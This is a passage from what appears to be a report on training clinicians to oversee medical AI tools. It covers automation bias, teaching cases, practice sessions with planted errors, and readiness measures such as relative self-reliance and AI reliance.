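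To illustrate the method, suppose the embolism tool misses 20 clots in 1,000 scans for a suspected clot. Ten of the missed clots are in patients who have had lung surgery, eight are on blurred scans, and three of these are in both groups. The tool also raises 40 false flags, 12 of which mark a lymph node beside an artery. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that radiologists currently follow the tool in all these cases and would get them right after one lesson.

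| Lesson | Mistakes prevented | Gain if all mistakes count equally | Gain if a missed clot counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search again after lung surgery | 10 missed clots | 10 | 50 |
| Search again on blurred scans | 8 missed clots | 8 | 40 |
| Check for lymph nodes beside arteries | 12 false flags | 12 | 12 |

The lesson on lymph nodes comes first if all mistakes count equally, but the lesson on lung surgery comes first if a missed clot counts five times as much as a false flag. With that weighting, the lesson on blurred scans still comes second, even though its value drops from 40 to 25 because the surgery lesson already covers three of its eight missed clots. The hospital has to make a clinical judgement about how much worse a missed clot is than a false flag before anyone runs the calculation. Five of the missed clots fit neither pattern, so the radiologist still has to search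 every scan.

The method also requires data on where users make mistakes. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with simulated users who each learned from 30 cases. With full information, the users' accuracy was 6.4 points below the best achievable. Without information about the users' own errors, the gap was 13.5 points, not much better than the 16.7 points with no teaching. Few hospitals record which scans their radiologists misread, so most would have to estimate where their radiologists make mistakes from audits or a reading test.

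### What people learned from selected cases

Mozannar and colleagues then taught real people, in four steps for each case:

1. The user answers the case.
2. She sees the correct answer, the AI's answer, and whether she should have relied on the AI.
3. She sees two contrasting cases that mark the edge of the lesson, along with words typical of the cases it covers.
4. She writes down the lesson in her own words.

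The participants were paid online workers who answered questions about short passages of text. A simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people worked through nine teaching cases and then answered 15 new questions without feedback, though they could look at their written lessons.

Of the 50 people, 25 correctly identified the topics on which the AI was good or bad. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question instead of its topic. One such lesson was that the AI was good at "people", when it was good at musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. With an earlier method of choosing and presenting examples, only 14 of 50 people found the right lessons.

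Teaching did not improve the overall results. On a 100-point scale that measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, the taught group averaged 58.2 and an untaught group 57.6. The comparison put the taught group at a disadvantage because they had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it, while the untaught group could see it first. Taught participants did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

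Among participants who were taught, those who found the right lessons scored 62.8 and the others scored 53.5. This difference may reflect how carefully people read, since careful readers would probably write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly without being taught. Even people with the right lessons did not always follow them.

### Putting the lessons into words

Half of the participants had failed to find the lesson, so an obvious improvement was to tell them what it was. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposed that developers write short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases and show them to users. Developers must first find those groups. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automated both finding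 the groups and writing the descriptions.

The method first records how people do a task alone, and when they rely on the AI before any training. Software then converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, and searches for regions where people rely on the AI when they should not, or ignore it when they should use it. A region must be neither too small nor too large, most of its cases must call for the same choice between relying on the AI and ignoring it, and correcting people's habits there must prevent enough mistakes to justify a lesson.

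A language model then describes each region from a sample of cases inside and outside it. The software looks for cases that the description gets wrong, and the language model revises the description. For one set of road images, the first description was of a highway at night in various kinds of weather. The software found a similar image of a busy city street at night that was outside the region. After two revisions, the description specified a clear, uncongested highway.

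Each lesson starts with a case for the user to answer. She then learns whether she and the AI were right, reads the description and the advice to use or ignore the AI, and can browse other cases from the region. At the end, she repeats the lessons whose cases she got wrong.

The researchers tested this on two tasks, again with paid online participants, about 50 in each group. In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images. In the other, they answered general-knowledge and academic questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

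| | Road images | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On the road images, people and AI together did slightly worse than either alone until onboarding raised their accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, to 82.6%. The gain was statistically significant and is the best result for the approach so far. A simpler version, which used regions from another method and gave no descriptions, reached 80.4%. That was not significantly better than no onboarding, but it was too close to the full version's result to show that the descriptions made the difference.

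Onboarding made no difference on the knowledge questions. The researchers suggest this was because the AI was far better than the participants, so relying on it was usually right, and because GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so participants already had reason to be careful.

Everyone in these experiments, including those without onboarding, first read a card about the AI. For the road images, the card gave the AI's accuracy as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 86% on images with none. These figures are of little use to someone deciding whether a blurred image contains a traffic light, because she would need to know the answer to pick the right figure. Likewise, a radiologist who reads that an AI misses small clots can look harder at the small arteries, but she still doesn't know which scans to search again. If she reads that it misses clots on blurred scans,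 she can identify those scans before she knows whether they show a clot.

### Errors without a visible pattern

Some errors follow no pattern that a user could learn. In the writing-assistant experiment by Rismani and colleagues, the group with the fuller explanation accepted more faulty suggestions. The software had chosen at random which suggestions to make faulty, so no rule about when to distrust the assistant would have helped either group.

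Most participants noticed that the assistant made mistakes. Some avoided the faulty suggestions, and others said they accepted them and corrected the errors. The two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and their letters were equally relevant, clear and suitable in tone. They differed in the small errors that remained. Rismani and colleagues suggest this may be because people who understood the assistant paid more attention to a suggestion's content than to its grammar.

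Both groups could have learned where to look for errors. The researchers had asked a language model to plant mistakes, such as a wrong word or a verb that did not agree with its subject, within the first eight words of a suggestion. A trainer who knew this could have told people to check the grammar at the start of each suggestion. The same approach may suit ambient scribes. A hospital that cannot predict which consultations its scribe will get wrong may still find that the errors cluster in drug doses, or in symptoms the patient denied, and teach doctors to check those parts of every draft.

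### Ten teaching cases for the embolism tool

No published clinical test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have taught clinicians a system's weaknesses through selected cases and then had them work on new ones. The nearest evidence is about exposure to errors in general. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and student radiographers tended to follow an imperfect AI system, which sometimes made their diagnoses less accurate. They trusted the system less after receiving its feedback. The study did not test whether selected cases could teach them which answers to doubt.

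A hospital that wants to try the method therefore has to adapt it from experiments with laypeople and check the results itself. The table shows a possible set for the embolism tool.

| Case | Tool's answer | Truth | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sharp scan, clot in a main artery | Flag | Clot | Most flags are right when a doctor suspects a clot |
| 2. Sharp scan, clot in a small branch | Flag | Clot | Look again before dismissing a flag |
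| 3. Sharp scan, clear arteries | No flag | No clot | The tool is usually right here, but finish the search |
| 4. Blurred scan of an older man, clot low in the lung | No flag | Clot | Search blurred scans as if the tool were off |
| 5. Blurred scan of a young woman, clot high in the lung | No flag | Clot | The blur matters, not the patient's age or the clot's position |
| 6. Sharp scan after lung surgery | No flag | Clot | The absence of a flag means little after lung surgery |
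| 7. Another sharp scan after lung surgery | Flag | Clot | A flag still counts after lung surgery |
| 8. Lymph node beside an artery | Flag | No clot | Check that the mark lies inside the artery |
| 9. Routine cancer check-up | Flag | No clot | Outside the intended use, and most flags here are false |
| 10. Scan of a child | No flag | No clot | Outside the intended use, so a right answer is no reason to trust it |

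The radiologist reads each scan with the tool's answer on the screen, as she would at work, and records her decision before she learns the correct answer. The trainer then shows her a contrasting scan. After case 4, this could be a sharp scan with a similar clot that the tool did flag. She writes down the lesson and compares it with the hospital's wording to avoid leaving with a wrong rule, as half of the participants did in 2021.

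Cases 6 and 7 are best taught together. If 20% of patients scanned after lung surgery have a clot and the tool finds half of the clots, about one in nine unflagged scans contains a clot, compared with one in 39 across all patients with a suspected clot. But if the tool's false-flag rate is still 5%, about 71% of its flags after lung surgery are correct. A radiologist who saw only case 6 might conclude that the tool is useless after surgery and dismiss correct flags.

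### How a teaching set can mislead

The tool is wrong in five of these ten teaching cases but in only six of every 100 ordinary scans for a suspected clot, so a radiologist could come away thinking that it is wrong half the time. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks that paid 50 cents each if it succeeded. They bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the failures came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. People seem to have attended more to how often the tool failed than to the kind of task it failed on, which is the opposite of what a teaching set is meant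 to achieve.

The trainer should therefore say that the hospital picked the cases for what they teach, and give the real error rate. A run of ordinary scans afterwards would show that rate better, though 50 of them would contain only about three errors. The lessons should still include failures. Dratsch and colleagues began their mammography experiment with ten correct suggestions to build trust, and the radiologists went on to follow many wrong ones. A supplier that chooses the cases has a reason to build trust in the same way. Mozannar and colleagues also warned in 2021 that fabricated AI answers could teach people to rely on a system whenever the trainer wants them to. A hospital should choose at least some of the cases from its own scans.

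Rare errors are a harder problem because nobody may know about them yet. If a tool fails in a particular way on one scan in 1,000, a test on 1,000 scans has a 37% chance of including no examples of that failure. The teaching set can't cover a failure that testing missed, and a user who has studied ten cases may believe she knows all the tool's weaknesses. According to the 2021 model, she falls back on her old habits when a scan resembles none of those cases. Training should replace those habits by teaching her to read unusual-looking scans fully and give the tool's answer little weight.

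Lessons can also fail to transfer to new cases. The player who overrode Marvin only on small red circles had learned from a real mistake but tied it to the wrong feature. A radiologist who saw only case 4 might do the same and become careful with older patients, so case 5 keeps the blur and changes everything else. She could also make the opposite mistake and distrust every unflagged scan equally, which would waste time on scans where the tool is reliable. The best way to check what she has learned is to give her new scans with the same weaknesses, which can be done through practice with planted errors. The lessons apply only to the version of the tool they came from, since an update may remove old errors and introduce new ones.

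## Practising oversight with right and wrong advice

Trainers can tell clinicians that an AI system makes mistakes, or have them work through practice cases in which it makes some. Telling them is quicker, but experiments on automated control rooms suggest it is much less effective. The participants in those experiments were engineering students, and the groups were small.

### Being told about failures and experiencing them

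In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared two ways of training 24 people to supervise a simulated life-support system, in which an automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. One group was only told that the aid could fail, while the other saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The second group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. That is about five people, too few to show whether the training prevented such errors.

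In a 2006 report on this kind of training, the same three researchers also noted that people who had seen wrong diagnoses did no extra checking while the aid reported no fault. They had learned to question its diagnoses but not to look for faults it had missed.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested the opposite kind of failure. They spent a four-hour session teaching 24 students to find and repair faults by hand. In the next session, they introduced a diagnostic aid and warned everyone to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults. The researchers gave feedback every 20 minutes, so nobody could overlook these misses. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and later misdiagnosed another.

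| | Warned only | Warned, and experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute with no alarm showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

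Practice with missed alarms made students better at finding faults when no alarm sounded, but it did not make them better at checking diagnoses. Hospitals should therefore train clinicians on every kind of error they want them to catch, such as missed clots and false alarms from the embolism tool, or omissions and invented details from an ambient scribe.

The students who had only heard a warning caught up after one real miss. People evidently learn quickly from a failure they notice. In a hospital, however, that first miss would leave a patient with an untreated clot.

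A larger experiment found that practice can also reduce the number of people who follow wrong advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested 88 students who had all passed a test on diagnosing faults by hand. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The number of correct diagnoses in between, either 5 or 20, made no significant difference.

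Among the students who worked with the aid for two hours, an early failure sharply reduced trust, which partly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses. Students who saw the failure looked at 97% of the relevant readings throughout, compared with 92% for those who did not. Trainers want this result because the students went back to using the aid but kept checking it.

Checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A trainer who only confirms that a radiologist scrolled through the whole scan would miss this kind of lapse.

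All of this took place within a few days, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both findings can be true if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two of the students who had seen an early failure still followed the wrong diagnosis.

### Four trials with physicians

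Four randomised trials come closer to clinical work. In each, physicians diagnosed up to six written cases, and graders scored their reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. None of the trials compared trained physicians with untrained ones.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave US physicians access to GPT-4 but no course in using it. Of the 50 participants, 29 had never used such a model or used one less than once a month.

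A group in Lahore, Pakistan, ran the other three trials, all with participants who had already taken a course on language models. The access trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether physicians did better with a model than without. The flawed-advice trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared sound advice with partly wrong advice. The traffic-light trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), added signals about how far to trust each answer.

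| Trial | Physicians and prior training | Groups compared | Reasoning score | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50, no course | GPT-4 and usual sources; usual sources only | 76%; 74% | +2 points (−4 to 8) |
| Access trial | 58, 20 hours | GPT-4o and usual sources; usual sources only | 71.4%; 42.6% | +27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Flawed-advice trial | 44, 20 hours | Advice wrong in 3 of 6 cases; sound advice | 73.3%; 84.9% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
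| Traffic-light trial | 72, at least 10 hours | Trust signals; no signals (advice wrong in 3 of 6 cases for both) | Not given in the abstract | +7.6 points (1.4 to 13.9) |

Physicians in both arms of the access trial had taken the course, so the trial measured the effect of the model and not of the training. It does not show that the course explains why the gain was 27.5 points in Pakistan and 2 in the United States. Physicians without the model scored only 42.6% in Pakistan, compared with 74% in the United States, which left far more room for improvement. The Pakistani trial also used a newer model. Goh and colleagues did find a larger gain among physicians who used language models at least monthly (5 points, against −0.5 for the rest), but the confidence interval ran from −7 to 16.

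A model may still help physicians who have not taken a course. Sánchez points out that the confidence interval for the American result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. In a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without.

The flawed-advice trial is the most relevant to oversight. The 20-hour course had covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Physicians could choose whether to look at the model's recommendations, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal summary service. The 14.0-point fall is an average over six cases, only three of which came with wrong advice. If scores on the other three did not change, the fall on the cases with wrong advice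 was about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the flawed-advice group and 90.5% in the other group.

Automation bias therefore persisted after the course. Everyone in the trial took the course, so the trial does not show whether the fall would have been larger than 14 points without it. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter article, reports that AI literacy training made no difference to the bias, but the trial could not have shown this without an untrained group. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. None of the four trials tested practising on one system with feedback after every case, which is different from taking a general course.

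In the traffic-light trial, ChatGPT-5.1 gave the advice. One group also saw how accurate the model had been on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. Because physicians saw the benchmark result and the case ratings together, the trial does not show which one helped.

This changed the system more than it taught the clinicians, because the signal showed them which advice to doubt. The signal works only when the other models recognise the error. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and other models may recognise these more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share. A hospital that uses such signals in practice sessions should also provide them in daily work, and the sessions should include cases in which a green signal is wrong.

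### Whether a less accurate person should overrule the system

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians who could use it. In the access trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians using it. This raises the objection that if a system is more accurate than the clinician overseeing it, teaching her to overrule it may make patients' care worse.

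Some algebra shows when the objection holds. Let *p* be the share of the system's answers that are right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that she corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she wrongly rejects. Then:

accuracy with oversight = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

This is higher than *p* only if *c* ÷ *f* is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The more accurate the system is, the more selective she has to be.

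| Accuracy of the system | How many times larger *c* must be than *f* | Most right answers she can reject without lowering accuracy, if she corrects half of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 94% (the embolism tool) | 15.7 | 3.2% |
| 98% | 49 | 1.0% |

If a radiologist corrects 30 of the embolism tool's 60 errors but rejects more than 30 of its 940 right answers, she ends up with more errors than the tool alone. She can accept more false alarms than this if a missed clot is worse than a false alarm.

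The main reply to the objection is that a person who is less accurate on average can still be right where the system is wrong. LUMS, the Lahore university that ran the access trial, reports that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the trial, says these cases involved red flags (signs of serious illness) and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. This is encouraging, but some of the 31% must be due to chance variation in scores. The figure also does not show that the physicians could tell at the time which cases they should decide for themselves.

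Written cases also favour the model. Goh and colleagues used cases based on real patients, but someone had already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen which results to include. The researchers refined the prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians had to write their own. On a ward, a physician may know things that were never entered into the computer, but she may also lack information that a written case would have given her.

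The reply justifies selective overruling, which is harder to teach than vigilance, but it does not justify letting every clinician reject an accurate system's output at will. Practice should therefore measure wrongly rejected advice as carefully as missed errors. If a department's radiologists keep rejecting too many correct flags, the hospital could require a colleague's opinion before anyone dismisses one. A person would still be in charge, but one person's mistake would be less likely to replace a right answer.

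### Finding errors in AI-written text

Overruling only the wrong advice is particularly hard when the AI writes fluently. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information written by GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of the statements the model had made up, or about one in six, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. The clinicians did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The encounters were simulated, and more experienced doctors might do better.

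Ashoo divides the checking of an AI-written answer into three steps. The reader has to confirm that the sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, that the answer interprets them correctly, and that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. Following a citation is easy, but judging the conclusion may require the reader to work through much of the evidence, because accurate statements can still lead to a wrong recommendation. A practice set made up entirely of invented references would teach only the easiest step.

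AI explanations can do more harm than good to people who know little about the subject. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

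An exercise with medical students shows why practice needs feedback. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot, ranked them again and rated how much the AI had influenced them. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change.

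Students whose accuracy rose and those whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could evidently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. No comparison group reconsidered the case without AI, so some answers may have changed just because students thought about the case again. The weakest students gained the most, partly because they had the most room to improve. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining coursework with practice on cases and teacher-led discussion.

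### A plan for a practice session

These findings suggest a five-step routine for each practice case. It has yet to face a trial as a whole, so a hospital should treat it as a starting point. For the embolism tool it would work like this:

1. **Own judgement.** The radiologist reads the scan with the tool's answer hidden. She records whether there is a clot, where it is and how sure she is.
2. **Advice.** The trainer reveals the tool's answer.
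3. **Check.** The radiologist returns to the images and writes down what she sees at any point of disagreement. If neither she nor the tool found a clot, she names the arteries she would search again and why.
4. **Decision.** She keeps or changes her reading and gives a short reason.
5. **Feedback.** She learns the correct answer at once, sees the finding on the image and compares it with her notes.

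Suppose she records the scan as clear, and the tool then flags an artery in the left lower lung. She looks again, writes "node beside the vessel, vessel fills normally", and keeps her reading. The feedback confirms that there is no clot. Writing the note matters because she has to examine the artery to describe it. Without the note, she could click through the same images without taking anything in, as some of Reichenbach's students seem to have done with their readings.

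Recording a radiologist's judgement before she sees the tool's advice also lets the trainer see how the advice affected it. Without that record, the trainer can't tell whether a radiologist who missed the same clot as the tool never saw it, or found it and then changed her mind because of the tool's advice.

| First reading | Tool's answer | Final reading | What the trainer should discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
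| Right | Wrong | Right | Which finding settled the matter |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Why she gave up a correct reading |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Whether she found the evidence or simply agreed |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | What would have persuaded her |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The clinical sign that both missed |

Practice also has to resemble the job. If the tool's flags are visible from the start in daily work, a radiologist who has practised only with the flags hidden has not practised resisting the temptation to stop searching early. A later part of the session should show the flags as she will see them on the ward list, with a realistic time limit. The trainer can still give feedback but will no longer know what the radiologist would have thought without the tool.

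To practise overseeing an AI scribe, a doctor can listen to a recorded consultation and list the facts that belong in the note before she sees the draft. She then compares the draft with her list, corrects the draft and learns what the trainer had changed. One draft might leave out an allergy, which her list lets her notice, and another might add a symptom that the patient denied.

When practising with a chat assistant, the doctor writes down her own diagnosis but leaves it out of her question, for the reasons Lopez and colleagues found. She then checks the answer using Ashoo's three steps. At least one practice answer should cite real sources correctly but recommend the wrong treatment for the patient described.

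### How many errors to plant

Practice would be slow at the embolism tool's normal error rate. The tool misses a clot in 2% of scans for a suspected clot, so a set of 30 ordinary scans has a 55% chance of including no missed clots. A trainer therefore has to add errors, but the results of Anthis and colleagues suggest that adding too many would teach radiologists to distrust a tool that is usually right.

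No study here compared different error rates in clinician training. Bahner and colleagues included two failures among ten training faults, which changed behaviour for that kind of failure. In Reichenbach's experiment, a single failure was enough to make a difference. The Lahore researchers put errors in half of the cases, but they were testing physicians. A session with that many errors would be a poor guide to normal work.

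A reasonable first session might have 30 scans, with the AI wrong on six (three missed clots and three false flags). If the other 24 are eight correct flags and 16 scans correctly left unflagged, 73% of the flags are right, not far from the usual 82%. But three of the 19 unflagged scans contain a clot, about one in six, compared with the usual one in 39. The trainer needs to tell radiologists both figures.

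A second set of 30 scans could then contain two errors, which is close to the normal rate. This gives radiologists practice with long runs of right answers, when attention fades. At four minutes a scan, each set takes two hours, so a department might run the two sets on different days.

The trainer should take the errors from the tool's own record wherever she can. If she invents one that the tool would never make, such as a flag on a rib, trainees get the wrong idea of where the tool fails. A careful radiologist must also be able to catch the planted errors from the images, because an error that nobody could detect teaches only that the tool is sometimes wrong.

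Right advice must be chosen just as carefully. A correct flag on an obvious clot gives a radiologist no practice in accepting help, because she has already found the clot. The session should include scans that her colleagues misread and the tool got right. If she rejects one of the 24 right answers, her rejection rate is 4%, above the 3.2% limit in the earlier calculation, but one rejection is weak evidence about one person. Ten radiologists would make 240 such decisions, enough for the department to tell whether the session is making them too suspicious.

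### Practice for novices and for experts

Trainees are probably at greater risk from wrong advice. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the inexperienced radiologists did worst when the suggestion was wrong. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, in which 21 clinicians assessed children's written records for autism, with help from AI software on half of the cases. When the software was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%.

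Those percentages are based on very few decisions. The reported figures imply that trainees received wrong advice four times and trained clinicians six times. The clinicians' confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong, so a trainer should not rely on trainees to notice when a case is beyond their ability.

A novice needs to be able to do the task before she can oversee a system that does it. The control-room students learned to diagnose faults by hand before they used the aid, and Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only those who passed a test. A trainee radiologist should likewise start by reading scans without the tool. The first planted errors can involve large clots on sharp images, which she can recognise, and the feedback has to teach radiology as well as the tool's weaknesses. Advice about automation bias will not help her if she misses a clot because she does not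 know what one looks like in a small branch.

Experts need harder cases, such as a small clot on a blurred scan near the end of a long list. They may also need more practice in accepting advice. In the autism study, the trained clinicians were right in 56% of cases when the software was right, no better than when it was wrong. This may be chance, because the study covered so few decisions, but it would also happen if the clinicians paid the software little attention. A session for consultants might keep the six planted errors and take half of the 24 right answers from scans that other consultants had misread.

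## Testing whether users are ready

In a practice session, a radiologist learns the correct answer after every scan. A readiness test uses new scans and withholds the answers until the end, to find out whether she can oversee the tool without that feedback. A hospital needs time and money to run such a test, but almost none to collect attendance lists, satisfaction forms and trust ratings.

### Attendance, satisfaction and trust

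Course attendance is the weakest of these measures of readiness. The physicians in the flawed-advice trial in Lahore had all taken a 20-hour course, and wrong AI advice still lowered their scores.

User satisfaction is also a poor measure of readiness, because people don't know about the errors they overlook. The FDA warns manufacturers that a user may make several errors during a test and then have no complaints when interviewed, so it wants them to observe how people perform critical tasks. Interviews can help explain what the observers saw but cannot replace observation.

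Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) that ratings of trust measure an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. A customer may distrust her bank's adviser and still decide that his advice is the best available. Even when people rate their own reliance, their ratings are only loosely related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. A high rating would not be reassuring either, because someone who follows all of a system's advice also follows its wrong advice.

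### Predicting the tool and knowing when not to use it

Asking for predictions tests a mental model directly. The trainer shows the radiologist 20 new scans without the embolism tool's answers, and she predicts whether the tool will be right on each one. The trainer should choose ten scans that the tool got right and ten that it got wrong, because on ordinary scans a radiologist who always predicted "right" would score about 94% without knowing the tool's weaknesses. On the balanced set, someone who guessed would score 15 or more only about once in 50 attempts.

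A low score does not always mean the training failed, because nobody can predict errors that follow no pattern. The trainer should therefore build the test set mainly from known error patterns, such as errors on blurred scans and scans after lung surgery, and include some blurred scans that the tool read correctly.

The radiologist should also be able to explain when not to use the tool. The FDA recommends using open-ended, neutral questions to test knowledge that an observer cannot see in someone's actions. For example, the trainer could ask "For which patients would you set the tool's answer aside, and what would you do instead?" rather than "Is the tool unsuitable for children?", which suggests the answer. The trainer can mark the reply against the hospital's specification for the tool. A good reply is necessary but not enough, because people can do well on a quiz and still accept faulty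 suggestions, as Rismani and colleagues found.

### Two measures of reliance

In the most informative test, the radiologist decides on some cases where the tool's advice is right and some where it is wrong. As in the practice session, she records her own reading, sees the tool's answer and then gives a final reading. The table shows a possible result. The names of the four outcomes come from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025).

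| First reading | Tool's answer | Final reading | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 10 |

Schemmer and colleagues derived two measures from these outcomes. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases she kept correct when she was right and the advice was wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share she corrected when she was wrong and the advice was right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas:

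RSR = Σ CSRᵢ ÷ Σ IAᵢ

RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ ÷ Σ CAᵢ

For each case *i*, IAᵢ is 1 if her first reading was right and the advice was wrong, and CSRᵢ is 1 if her final reading was also right. CAᵢ is 1 if her first reading was wrong and the advice was right, and CAIRᵢ is 1 if she then corrected it. Otherwise each term is 0. In the example:

RSR = 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70

RAIR = 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60

A perfect overseer would have an RSR and a RAIR of 1. A radiologist who never changed her mind would have an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and one who always followed the tool's advice would have the reverse.

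The formulas leave out every case in which the radiologist and the tool agreed at first. If she reads a scan as clear, and still reports it as clear after the tool raises no flag, nobody can tell whether the tool influenced her. Counting such cases would inflate her score. If the test also included 55 scans that she and the tool both read correctly, she would have ended up right on 70 of the 80 scans with right advice, or 88%, even though she corrected only 60% of her mistakes. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), which covers four medical studies with 330 clinicians, likewise presents measures of an AI system's influence that go beyond users' agreement with it.

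A single combined score can hide a poor result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. RAIR and RSR can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given examples in their explanations had a higher RAIR than people given only a list of important features, but a lower RSR than people given no explanation. A hospital should report both measures.

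This kind of test cannot detect whether the radiologist searches hastily when the tool has already left a scan unflagged, because she finishes her own search before she sees the tool's answer. To test for this, the trainer can have her read some scans with the tool's answers visible from the start and others, equally difficult, without the tool. If she misses more clots in the first set, the tool is making her search worse.

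The measures also assume that the AI's answer is either right or wrong, so a doctor who corrects an AI scribe's draft needs a different score. The trainer could count how many errors planted in the draft she fixed and how many correct statements she wrongly changed.

### What the scores mean for patients

An RSR of 0.70 is hard to judge by itself because its effect depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs in daily work. Suppose the radiologist would read 930 of 1,000 scans correctly on her own, and the tool would read 940 correctly. The table applies her test scores to those scans and assumes she never changes her mind when the tool agrees with her.

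| Before she sees the advice | Scans | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 890 | 890 |
| Radiologist wrong, tool right | 50 | 30 |
| Radiologist right, tool wrong | 40 | 28 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 948 |

She and the tool do better together than either does alone. With the same RAIR, she would need an RSR above 0.50 to outperform the tool. A department can work out its own minimum scores this way once it has estimated the second column from a reading test. It should also repeat the calculation for missed clots alone, since even with 948 correct readings, she could miss more clots than the tool would have.

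Good scores do not prove that a clinical AI tool is worth having. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticises research that judges clinical AI mainly by trust, reliance and accuracy on a narrow task, because these measures miss other ways the AI could help clinicians.

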